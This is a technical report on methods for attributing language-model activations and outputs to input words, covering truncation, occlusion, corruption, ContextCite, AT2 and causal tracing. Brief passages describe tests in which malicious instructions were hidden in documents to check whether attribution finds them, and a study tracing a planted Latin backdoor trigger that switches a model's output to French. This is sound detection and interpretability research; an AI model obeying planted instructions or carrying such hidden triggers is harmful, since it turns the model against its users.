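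*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) blocks attention to the chosen tokens, as Vakilian and colleagues did for truncation. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the researcher blocks the first. Blocking it before the weights are normalized raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Blocking it afterwards leaves them at 0.3 and 0.1, so the head passes on less than it normally would.

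In a left-to-right model, a block of the first kind gives later tokens the same activations as deleting the word and keeping the original position numbers, because no later token can draw on the blocked word in any layer. The problem of changed meaning therefore remains. With Charlie's sentence blocked, the model can still connect "he" only with John.

In all four variants, the start token should stay in place, as in truncation, and Captum's tutorial never removes it.

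### Why no filler is neutral

A model responds to any token according to its training, including a filler meant to carry no information. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun.", which a model predicted to be positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma seemed to account for about nine percentage points of the prediction.

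Kim and colleagues called replacing a word with padding "zero erasure" because padding is token zero in their vocabulary. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's 2016 erasure method instead set the word's vector to zeros, so the "zero" baselines in two papers may be different methods. In several reviews, zero erasure gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to". Kim and colleagues compared it with a method that averages the prediction over plausible replacement words. Across 500 explanations, words that annotators had labelled neutral scored 0.175 on average with zero erasure and 0.053 with the averaging method.

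The padding maps were still useful. On average, a review's ten highest-scoring tokens included 64 percent of its positively labelled words, against 72 percent for the averaging method. Padding mainly distorted the low scores, so an unimportant word can look moderately important.

Changing the filler helped only a little. Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words of each review with likely alternatives, up to a fifth of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the model's predicted probability. A smaller area is better because it means the prediction depended more on the words the map scored highest. The area was 0.528 for maps made with padding and 0.517 for maps made with the unknown-word token. They did not test the mask token because their classifiers had not been trained with it.

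Left-to-right models have worse options for the filler token. BERT is trained to fill in masked words, so its mask token has a learned meaning close to "some word belongs here". Left-to-right models usually have no such training and often no mask token, and some have no padding token either. Captum's Llama 2 tutorial uses the end-of-sequence token as padding, a common workaround. With that setup, replacing a word with the padding token would put an end-of-text marker in the middle of a sentence.

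Replacing a word's embedding with zeros does not remove the position's influence either. In a model such as Llama, whose attention has no constant terms, every later token gives the zeroed position an attention score of 0 in the first layer. Attention weights depend on the exponential of the score, and e⁰ is 1, so the position still takes some attention away from real words. It also receives information from earlier words in that layer, so its vector is no longer zero afterwards. The average embedding at least contains whatever all tokens have in common. But averaging thousands of vectors that point in different directions usually gives a much shorter vector, which never occurred in training.

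These problems favour deletion or an attention block over any filler when the model reads from left to right. Instead of trying to represent the word's absence, a researcher can also choose a specific alternative as the baseline. Captum's tutorial replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", so the score shows the effect of one city compared with the other. Palm Coast made "playing golf" more likely than Seattle did, and "hiking" less likely. To avoid depending on one alternative, a researcher can average over many. Kim and colleagues did this with words proposed by BERT, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) does it with a left-to-right model's own probabilities. Both approaches replace the word's content, which makes them forms of corruption.

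### Removing several words at once

If several words supply the same information, a researcher can remove a longer stretch of text. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, defined a sliding-window version. To score word t, they removed every span of N consecutive words that contains it, one span at a time, and averaged the changes. With s for the network's score for a class before conversion to a probability,

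omit_N(t) = (1/N) × sum over j = 1, …, N of [ s(full text) − s(text without words t−N+j to t+j−1) ]

occ_N(t) = (1/N) × sum over j = 1, …, N of [ s(full text) − s(text with N zero vectors in place of those words) ]

They use "omission" for deletion and "occlusion" for replacement with a baseline, but this report uses "occlusion" for both. In "the children with the telescope", the three spans for "with" at N = 3 are "the children with", "children with the" and "with the telescope". For an attribution map of an activation, the readout at the read position replaces s, and no span may include the read position. Words near the read position or the start of the text therefore have fewer than N spans to average over.

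Wider windows take no extra runs, because a text of n words contains n − N + 1 spans of length N. Each run contributes to the scores of all N words in its span.

Poerner and colleagues tested the formulas on two tasks. For the first, they shuffled sentences from restaurant and shop reviews, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each group as positive or negative. A method scored a hit if its top word came from a review with the predicted label. In the second task, a network read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Here a hit meant that the top word was the verb's subject. The table gives the share of hits for the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and for the verb task it counts only cases the network predicted correctly.

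| Window | Reviews, deletion | Reviews, zero vectors | Verbs, deletion | Verbs, zero vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 3 words | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 7 words | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

On the reviews, single-word occlusion with zero vectors was barely better than picking a word at random, which scored 0.70. Widening the window to three words made it one of the best methods. On the verbs, widening the window to seven words made it slightly worse than always picking the word just before the verb, which scored 0.66.

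The gain probably arises because a review expresses its opinion several times. Deleting "great" changes little if "delicious" comes two words later, but a wider window can remove both. The loss comes from averaging. Suppose only the subject of the sentence matters, and removing any span that contains it changes the readout by E. The subject then scores E. The word beside it shares N − 1 of its N spans with the subject, so it scores E × (N − 1)/N, which is 86 percent of E at N = 7. A small disturbance from broken grammar can then push that word into first place.

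Results also differed between networks. With zero vectors, a convolutional network scored 0.61, 0.59 and 0.70 on the reviews as the window widened, where chance was 0.66. Poerner and colleagues suggest that single-word deletion did worse than zero vectors on the verbs because a placeholder disrupts the syntax less than a missing word. But that comparison used small recurrent networks and may not hold for a transformer, where a placeholder takes attention weight from the other words.

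A fixed window also groups words by position, whether or not they belong together. Captum lets users define the groups. Its tutorial removes or replaces "Palm Coast" together with "FL", so that the prompt never places Palm Coast in Washington State, and does the same with "Dave" and "His". Grouping by meaning avoids the blurring caused by overlapping windows, but the user has to choose the groups.

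### Saving runs without changing the method

Mapping a 5,000-word document takes 5,001 runs. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses three main techniques to reduce the computation when the readout is the log-probability of a model's whole response and the units are sentences or paragraphs.

- They stored the intermediate results for the text before each removed unit, since a left-to-right model computes the same values there every time. In theory this saves about half the computation. In practice it made the process about 1.6 times as fast.
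- They removed whole paragraphs first, kept the few with the highest scores and then removed single sentences from those. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- They computed the scores with a smaller model from the same family, using the large model's response. Scores from models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.88 and 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

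Combinations of these techniques were more than 300 times as fast as the full procedure, with some loss of accuracy. The scores target an output, but the first technique works unchanged for an activation because the values before the removed word don't depend on the readout. The second should work when effects roughly add up, and two redundant sentences in the same paragraph can't mask each other's effects. The third fails for activations because a smaller model has different vectors and neurons, so it has no counterpart to the activation under study. At most, the smaller model can help narrow down which passages to test in the large one.

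### Fitting a linear model to random removals

ContextCite reduces the number of runs by removing many units at once. Each run keeps or drops every sentence at random with probability one half. Writing vᵢ = 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and p for the probability of the model's original response, the method fits

log[ p / (1 − p) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds, which works better than a probability as a sum because it has no upper or lower limit. The fit includes a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. If only k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k × log(d), so document length has little effect on it. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

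Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues judged the method by how far the log-probability of a response fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. With 32 runs, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and one-at-a-time removal on question answering and summarization. They also hid malicious instructions in documents, and the method ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. This is an easy test, since one passage determines the whole response. On a set of twenty handwritten attacks that were more varied and used a smaller model, the planted sentence came first in 90 percent of cases.

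The weights measure something different from occlusion scores, because the random runs remove a word when about half of everything else is missing too, while occlusion removes only that word. Suppose a text has just two clues, and the readout is 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. Occlusion gives each clue a score of 0. In the random runs, each clue matters whenever the other is missing, which is half the time, so a fit without the penalty gives each a weight of 0.5. If the readout needs both clues, occlusion gives each a score of 1, but the fitted weights are still 0.5. The linear model thus finds redundant words that occlusion misses, but its weights can't distinguish them from words that are needed together. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues expect poor fits when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the linear model's predictions against a few removals left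 out of the fit.

On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the linear model predicted the effects of random removals less accurately for words than for sentences, and the researchers concluded that it may need more runs for words. They suggest that more words than sentences matter to each statement, and that words depend more strongly on one another. Dropping half the words also produces far less natural text than dropping one. For a 40-word prompt, where occlusion takes 41 runs, the linear model would save few runs or none.

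ContextCite fits the probability of a response. To study a neuron or a projection, a researcher would fit its value instead and keep the read position in every run. Squared distance is a poor target because it doesn't add up even when the changes in the activation do. If two words each contribute the same vector d to the activation, removing one gives a squared distance of ‖d‖², but removing both gives 4‖d‖², not 2‖d‖². It would be better to fit the whole activation, with a vector for each word instead of a single weight. The length of a word's vector would be its distance score, and the vector's projection onto any direction would give a signed score without further runs.

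### Predicting the effect from attention

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry went a step further and avoided removals on new texts altogether. Their method, AT2, starts from the attention weights that the model computes anyway. These are unreliable when simply averaged over heads, so AT2 learns a coefficient for each head:

score(i) = sum over heads h of θ(h) × A(h, i)

Here A(h, i) is the attention from head h to source i, which may be a token or a sentence, averaged over the tokens of the generated statement. To learn the coefficients θ, they made 32 random removals from each of 2,000 training examples, about 64,000 runs in total, and chose the values whose scores best predicted the results. They used only single tokens as sources in training, but the coefficients also worked for sentences.

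In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as linear fits that used many removals on each text, even though plain averaged attention did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself. After the model had generated its response, computing the scores took less than half as long as running the model once more. Including training, AT2 takes less total computation than 32 removals per text once it has been used on more than 2,000 texts.

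AT2 also targets an output. For an activation, A(h, i) would have to be the attention from the read position in layers up to the one under study, and the training target would be the change in the readout. Each new layer or readout would need its own coefficients. Signed readouts are also a problem because attention weights are never negative, so a head that attends equally to "delicious" and "awful" adds the same amount to both scores, even if one word raises the tone and the other lowers it. Multiplying each weight by the projection of what the head copies from that word would restore the sign. Information that reaches the read position through an intermediate token, such as a comma, would still be hard to trace to its original word, because the read position attends to the comma.

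### Training a model to predict a removal

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe the effect of removing part of a prompt. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B changed its answer when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict, from the question and the hint, whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the answer would then be.

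The trained copy got both parts right in 83.4 percent of cases. A Llama model with the same training scored 58.1 percent, and Qwen3-8B without the training scored 8.9 percent. The untrained model predicted a change in 8.6 percent of cases, although the answer changed in about half of them. Simply asking a model which parts of its prompt mattered is therefore a poor substitute for removing them, at least for hints of this kind.

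The 83.4 percent figure is weak evidence about attribution maps of ordinary text, because the removed part was always a hint in a fixed format at the end of the question, and the target was the chosen answer, not a score for each word. Predicting an activation would require training examples made by real occlusion. Each input would contain the text, the occluded word and the read position, and the correct reply would be the change in the readout. The input would also have to specify which neuron or direction the question is about. Li, Guo and colleagues have a technique for this from another experiment in the same paper. They inserted a vector from the model under study among the trained model's input embeddings and had the trained model describe what the vector represents.

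## Corruption: replacing words with other tokens or noise

Corruption replaces a word with different content, such as "Paris" with "Rome", and measures how much the readout changes. A researcher scores word i as follows.

1. Run the model on the original text and record the readout R at the read position.
2. Replace word i with another word w, run the model again and record the readout R(w) at the same token.
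3. Repeat with other replacements, each drawn with some probability q(w).
4. Subtract the average from the original readout:

score(i) = R − sum over w of q(w) × R(w)

With 20 replacements for each of 40 words, the map takes 801 runs, compared with 41 for occlusion. Each replacement should have as many tokens as the original word so that the other words keep their positions.

Averaging needs more care when the readout is a distance. If a′ is the activation after a replacement and ā is the average of these activations, then

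average of ‖a − a′‖² = ‖a − ā‖² + average of ‖a′ − ā‖²

The last term measures how much the replacements' effects differ from one another, which doesn't depend on the original word. It can give an unremarkable word a high score just because other words in that place would have had very different effects. Averaging the corrupted activations before taking a single distance removes this term.

Inserting one average embedding does not give the same result as averaging the effects of many replacements, because the network is not linear. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws this distinction for activations inside a network. It favours averaging the effects of many replacements taken from real inputs, since each replacement is a set of values the network actually produces.

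### What a replacement adds

Occlusion compares a text that has the word with a text that lacks it. Corruption puts another token or noise in the word's place, so it removes the old word's information and also adds information from the replacement.

| Text | Activation (city, France, Italy) | Squared distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" (original) | (2, 3, 0) | 0 |
| "Rome" in its place | (2, 0, 3) | 18 |
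| Word deleted | (0, 0, 0) | 13 |

Half of the 18 comes from the Italian content that "Rome" added. The city entry doesn't change in the swap, even though it depends on "Paris" in the original activation. A corruption score therefore measures what distinguishes the word from its alternatives in the activation and leaves out what they have in common.

Replacing words with other words is useful if the researcher chooses the replacements for a purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give several examples in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre isolates what the model computes about the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian isolates the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" isolates which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. They also warn that replacing Angela Merkel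 with Joe Biden in a sentence about a country's leader will miss any part of the model that only detects that the person is a political leader.

The inserted content can affect the output more than the loss of the original content does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaced the outputs of components inside a network with a constant, and searched for the constant that did the least damage. The usual choices (zero, the average, or a value from another input) typically did far more damage than this best constant, so most of the damage measured with them came from the substitute. The experiments did not replace words, but they are a reason to try several replacements before trusting a large score.

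### Four kinds of replacement

| Replacement | Example for "Paris" | What the score compares | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | "spoon" | The word with the vocabulary at large | The text rarely makes sense |
| Likely token | "London" | The word with what the context suggests | The score can vanish if the context implies the word |
| Matched contrast | "Rome" | The word with one chosen alternative | Everything the two words share is invisible |
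| Noise | The embedding of "Paris" plus random numbers | The word with a vector that matches no token | The result depends on the amount of noise |

Random tokens are the easiest to produce, but they are no more neutral than the filler tokens used in occlusion. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one irrelevant word, such as "banana" or "giraffe", to the end of 900 questions. When the models had to answer in a single token, accuracy fell in all seven, from 59.1 to 45.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 64.7 to 60.3 percent for GPT-5 nano. (The drop was not statistically significant for the smallest Llama model, and with free-form answers the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.)

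Replacing a word with a matched contrast avoids nonsense but takes manual work, since the two words must fit the same sentence, have the same number of tokens and differ in the respect under study. Replacing it with likely tokens is a compromise, because a language model can supply them automatically for any text.

### Averaging over likely words

In input marginalization, the method of Kim and colleagues, BERT proposes the replacements. The researcher hides word i behind BERT's mask token, and BERT returns a probability p(w | rest) for every word that could stand there. If f is the target model's probability for the class it predicted, the score is

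score(i) = log-odds[f(original text)] − log-odds[sum over w of p(w | rest) × f(text with w in place i)]

The log-odds are defined as in ContextCite, but with base-2 logarithms. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues used only candidates with probability above 0.00001 and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

The weighting explains why the method gives punctuation low scores. In "It's also, clearly, great fun.", replacing the second comma with "not" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.979 to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so this replacement lowers the weighted average by about 0.001. Replacing the comma with "a", which has a probability of 0.009, leaves the prediction at 0.977.

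Kim and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on pairs of sentences that agree, conflict or are unrelated. On 700 reviews, its area in their replacement test was 0.497, against 0.528 for padding (smaller is better). The method gave "bit" a negative score in a review that called a film a bit disappointing. BERT's alternatives include stronger words such as "very", so the actual word made the review less negative than expected. Padding did not show this because it doesn't compare "bit" with words for other degrees of disappointment.

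The formula can also be applied to two words at once. With both words hidden, BERT fills one gap, then fills the other given the first replacement. This can reveal a pair of redundant words that each score zero when replaced alone, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, independently proposed nearly the same method, OLM. It subtracts probabilities instead of log-odds:

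OLM(i) = f(original text) − sum over w of p(w | rest) × f(text with w in place i)

They estimated the sum by drawing 100 words from BERT for each position. A companion score, OLM-S, is the standard deviation of f over those draws. It measures how much the choice of word matters in that position and doesn't depend on the original word. When f is a single number, such as a neuron's value, the square of OLM-S is the spread term in the distance formula above.

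One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Of the methods they compared, only OLM and OLM-S gave "forced" a high score, because of the replacements BERT suggested. Replacing "forced" with "warm" lowered the classifier's probability for a negative review to 0.0007, and "beautiful" lowered it to 0.00014, even though "condescending" was still there. With "cold" or "old" it stayed at 1. The high score therefore reflects the effect of "warm" and "beautiful" more than whether the negative classification depended on "forced".

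Harbecke and Alt compared OLM with deletion on three tasks, using versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The average correlation between the two methods' word scores was 0.60 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammar makes sense, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, while a likely replacement usually does not. The correlations show that the methods differ, but not which is better.

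### When the context already implies the word

A likely replacement is often the original word itself. If BERT gives the original word probability p₀, that share of the average is identical to the original prediction, and OLM's formula becomes

OLM(i) = (1 − p₀) × [f(original text) − average of f over the other words]

The bracket cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 − p₀, however important the word is. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found this problem in input marginalization. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, which would cap its OLM score at 0.021. In "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", "hot" has a probability of 0.9997, so its cap would be 0.0003. Input marginalization uses log-odds and has no such fixed cap, but it also scored these words near zero, even after Pham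 and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights three times.

The same factor, 1 − p₀, shrinks the score of a predictable word when the readout comes from an activation. A low score then means that the word added little to what the other words implied, though the activation may still encode it strongly. A researcher can remove the factor by excluding the original word from the candidates and rescaling the other probabilities, but the remaining candidates may fit badly. For example, BERT's next suggestion after "stepping" was "rolling".

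Pham and colleagues also questioned the evidence for input marginalization. The test that Kim and colleagues designed uses BERT to replace the highest-scoring words, and input marginalization also uses BERT to replace words. On film reviews, input marginalization beat deletion in this test, with an area of 0.492 against 0.507 (lower is better). When Pham and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words instead, deletion did better, with 0.424 against 0.473. Other tests, including retraining the classifier and comparing the maps with human highlights, gave no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion.

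They did find a benefit when many words were missing at once. Like ContextCite, LIME fits a linear model to random removals, and each of its texts is missing about half the words. Filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions consistently improved LIME's maps in the retraining tests, but not in the comparison with human highlights. So natural-looking text seems to matter more when a large part of the original is missing.

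### Replacing many words in each run

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces words in the input with likely alternatives. It applies this method to models that write text from left to right, to explain why the model predicted a particular next word.

1. Give every token a random score.
2. Choose 30 percent of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
3. Measure the drop Δ in the probability of the original next word.
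4. Add log[(1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)] to the scores of the replaced tokens and subtract it from the others.
5. Replace the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores. If the original next word is still among the model's top three, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

A drop of 0.4, for example, adds 0.85 to the score of each replaced token. An unimportant token also gets this increase if it is replaced along with an important one, but over many rounds the important token gets it more often. The formula works only for changes between −1 and 1, so a researcher who uses a neuron or a projection as the readout has to rescale its values first.

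Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on three datasets. In LongRA, the model must name a word related to an earlier one (such as "Nashville" after "Tennessee") despite a distracting sentence. TellMeWhy contains questions about short stories, and WikiBio contains the openings of biographies. They scored each map by blanking out parts of the token embeddings in proportion to the word scores and measuring the change in the prediction. ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 averages by task or model. The seven methods it was compared with used gradients, attention or LIME, so the results don't show whether it beats plain deletion.

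The appendix compares RoBERTa's suggestions with random tokens, and the results favour likely words less than Zhao and Shan suggest. Random tokens scored higher in all six models on the measure of how much the prediction changes when the important tokens are removed, and in four on the companion measure, which keeps the important tokens. But the method was much faster with RoBERTa's tokens. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, it stopped after an average of 239 rounds, compared with 4,379 for random tokens. The extra rounds may explain some of the random tokens' better scores.

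### Noise on the embedding

To corrupt a token with noise, the researcher adds a random number to each entry of its embedding and runs the model as usual. The random numbers usually come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. This method doesn't require a replacement word.

The effect of corruption depends heavily on the amount of noise. Researchers often use noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. In a space of many dimensions, this noise is about three times as long as a typical embedding and nearly perpendicular to it, so the noisy vector has a cosine of roughly 1/√10, or 0.32, with the original. With noise of one standard deviation, the cosine is about 0.71, and much of the word's identity probably survives. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can still give the right answer when the noise is slightly below three standard deviations.

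In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) keep the noise small. For each token, they search for the largest multiple k of a noise vector that leaves the model's predicted next word unchanged. They then take the smallest k found for any token in the text, add that amount of noise to one token at a time, and score each token by how much the predicted word's probability drops. They use ten noise vectors per text.

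They tested six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters with nearly the same measures as Zhao and Shan, this time including occlusion among the competing methods. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio between a method's result and that of random maps, so zero means the method did no better than random.

| Dataset | Noiser | Occlusion | Best other rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (simple facts) | 1.81 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
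| LongRA | 5.07 | 3.01 | 2.58 |
| WikiBio | 5.58 | 3.67 | 2.55 |

I would treat the size of the lead with caution. The measures blank out random entries of the embeddings, so they may favour a method that also perturbs embeddings, much as the BERT test favoured input marginalization. Eight of the nine rival methods also have LongRA results that are identical to four decimals for the two Gemma models, which looks like a copying error.

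With small noise, the model still receives something close to the original word, so the score measures how steeply the prediction changes around that word rather than the effect of replacing it. For a signed readout such as a projection, small noise raises the value about as often as it lowers it, so the changes average out to nearly zero even for an important word. Averaging the squared changes avoids this. An activation has no predicted word that could flip, so a researcher would need another limit on the noise, such as a minimum cosine with the original activation.

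### Causal tracing: from source words to positions and layers

The methods so far score the input words. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used corruption to find where in the network the information from those words ends up. Its method, causal tracing, has three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher stores every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
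2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise of three standard deviations to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In a restored run, the subject has the same noise, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one position and layer with the stored clean one and lets the computation continue. There is one such run for each position and layer.

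The total effect of the subject words is the fall from the clean run to the corrupted run, which is an ordinary corruption score. The indirect effect of an activation is the rise from the corrupted run to a run in which that activation is restored.

Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent across 1,000 facts that the model had answered correctly without noise. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, but this was guaranteed because the model computes its answer from the final activation there. At the last subject token, restoring the output of ten neighbouring feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while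 restoring attention recovered 1.6.

Some cases differ from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive activation was at "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of Windows Media Player it was at "Windows".

Tracing an activation instead of an answer requires only a change of readout. The researcher corrupts a source word, restores one stored activation and calculates how much of the readout comes back:

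recovery = (readout restored − readout corrupted) / (readout clean − readout corrupted)

In a left-to-right model, the search can start at the corrupted word. The fraction becomes unstable if the corruption barely changed the readout. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) handles such cases by capping the most extreme 5 percent of values at each end. Leaving out words with corruption scores near the noise floor would prevent most of these cases.

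In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced information this way from source words to one read position. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Restoring all the trigger positions recovered about 100 percent of the effect from the first layer on. Restoring only the last position recovered little at first, then increasingly more through layers 3 to 7, where attention combines the trigger's information. In many later layers, a classifier trained to recognise French still labelled the activation at that position English, although corrupting it removed the trigger's effect.

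### What a successful restoration proves

A restored activation contains everything that earlier layers and positions contributed to it in the clean run. High recovery therefore shows that the activation is enough to bring the readout back, given the rest of the corrupted text, but not that the information originated there.

The opposite experiment puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, as Dahiya and Blondin did with the second "John", to test whether the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two experiments can give different results. If either of two activations is enough, restoring one brings back the readout, but corrupting one changes nothing. Corrupting one does destroy the effect if both are necessary, but then restoring only one does nothing.

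The choice of contrasting prompts also limits what an experiment can show. *Attribution Patching* uses a prompt like Dahiya and Blondin's, in which John and Mary visit a shop and John then hands over a bag. Nanda changes the second "John" to "Mary". In the early layers of GPT-2 small, only the activation at that second name restored the right answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token without passing through the words in between. The experiment traces the information about which name was repeated, but not how the model determines that the answer should be a name, because both prompts required one.

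Restoring each attention head of GPT-2 XL separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda's shortcut estimates the effects of all these restorations from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slope of the readout with respect to each activation. Each estimate is the difference between the clean and corrupted activations multiplied by that slope. The shortcut works fairly well for single heads but poorly for whole residual-stream vectors, which still need separate runs.

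### Noise and swaps give different locations

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated several restoration experiments with noise of three standard deviations and with matched swaps, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

| Task | Model | Result with noise compared with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | GPT-2 XL | Peak in the feed-forward blocks 2 to 5 times as high |
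| Addition and subtraction | GPT-J | Effects less concentrated, by a factor of up to 4 |
| Multiplication | GPT-J | Nearly the same |
| Naming a later year | GPT-2 small | Partly different attention heads |

The first row concerns Meng and colleagues' result. On 145 pairs of facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. The arithmetic results show the opposite pattern, so noise does not always exaggerate peaks.

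For the last row, the model completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and the swap changed "45" to "01". When the readout was the gap between the scores for later and earlier years, noise and swaps each found five heads with a positive effect, and three were the same. Zhang and Nanda therefore overstate their results when they describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint. But under every readout, noise missed one head that swaps found and earlier research had also identified.

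They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from the task with John and Mary, where certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 58 percent of their attention. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the two names exchanged. After noise, they gave 26 percent to one name and 21 percent to the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that controls them brought back the full effect after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. Under noise, one head that helps with the task appeared to harm it.

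The choice of words to corrupt mattered as much as the method. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three copying heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", nearly every combination of method and readout found all three. Corrupting the two earlier names traces the names themselves, whereas corrupting the repeated one traces which name the model should avoid.

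Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable pair exists, and Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had largely stopped using noise. But noise has remained common because it works on any text, without a matching second text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses noise of three standard deviations, measured separately for each model. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) gains one advantage of swaps by choosing a specific wrong answer, such as "Milan" for a road in Virginia, and measuring the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers.

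Newer evidence suggests that the two methods can agree on coarse locations. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models that judge whether an image shows something unsafe, to find the layer at which the final token's activation starts to determine the verdict. This was layer 44, 18 and 26 with matched pairs of images, and 45, 19 and 24 with noise on the image tokens, counting only the runs in which the noise changed the verdict. The disagreements Zhang and Nanda found were about the height of a peak and about single attention heads. Noise may therefore be enough to find roughly which layer information reaches the read position at, but claims about particular components need a matched swap.

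## Why the three maps disagree

Truncation, occlusion and corruption can rank the words of a text differently even when a researcher runs all three correctly. The maps differ because a word's effect on an activation depends on which other words are present when the researcher removes it and on what replaces it.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts removal-based methods by three choices: how they remove part of the input, which quantity they measure (which can be a hidden-layer activation), and how they turn the measurements into a score for each part. Truncation and occlusion can differ only in how they compute the scores, while occlusion and corruption differ only in how they remove words. A researcher can therefore find out why two maps disagree by changing one choice at a time, for example by replacing the early words with the filler used for occlusion instead of cutting them.

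### An invented example

The example below is invented, with round numbers that are easy to check by hand. The text consists of "Paris", "French", "river" and "bank", followed by a fixed word at the read position. The readout is the value of one neuron:

- 1.0 if the text contains "Paris" or "French" or both
- plus 0.4 if it contains both "river" and "bank"

The full text gives 1.4, and the read word alone gives 0.

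| Method | Paris | French | river | bank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting from the front | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Growing from the front | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Corruption | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

When the researcher cuts words from the front, the readings are 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. Cutting "Paris" changes nothing because "French" is still there. Cutting "French" then removes the last reference to France and lowers the reading by 1.0. Cutting "river" breaks up the pair "river" and "bank" and lowers the reading by the remaining 0.4, so cutting "bank" has no further effect.

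As words are added in order from the start of the text, the readings are 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4. "Paris" adds the full 1.0, so "French" adds nothing. "River" has no effect until "bank" completes the pair.

Occlusion removes one word at a time and leaves the other three in place. The readout stays at 1.4 when "Paris" or "French" is removed, so both score 0. It drops to 1.0 when "river" or "bank" is removed, so both score 0.4.

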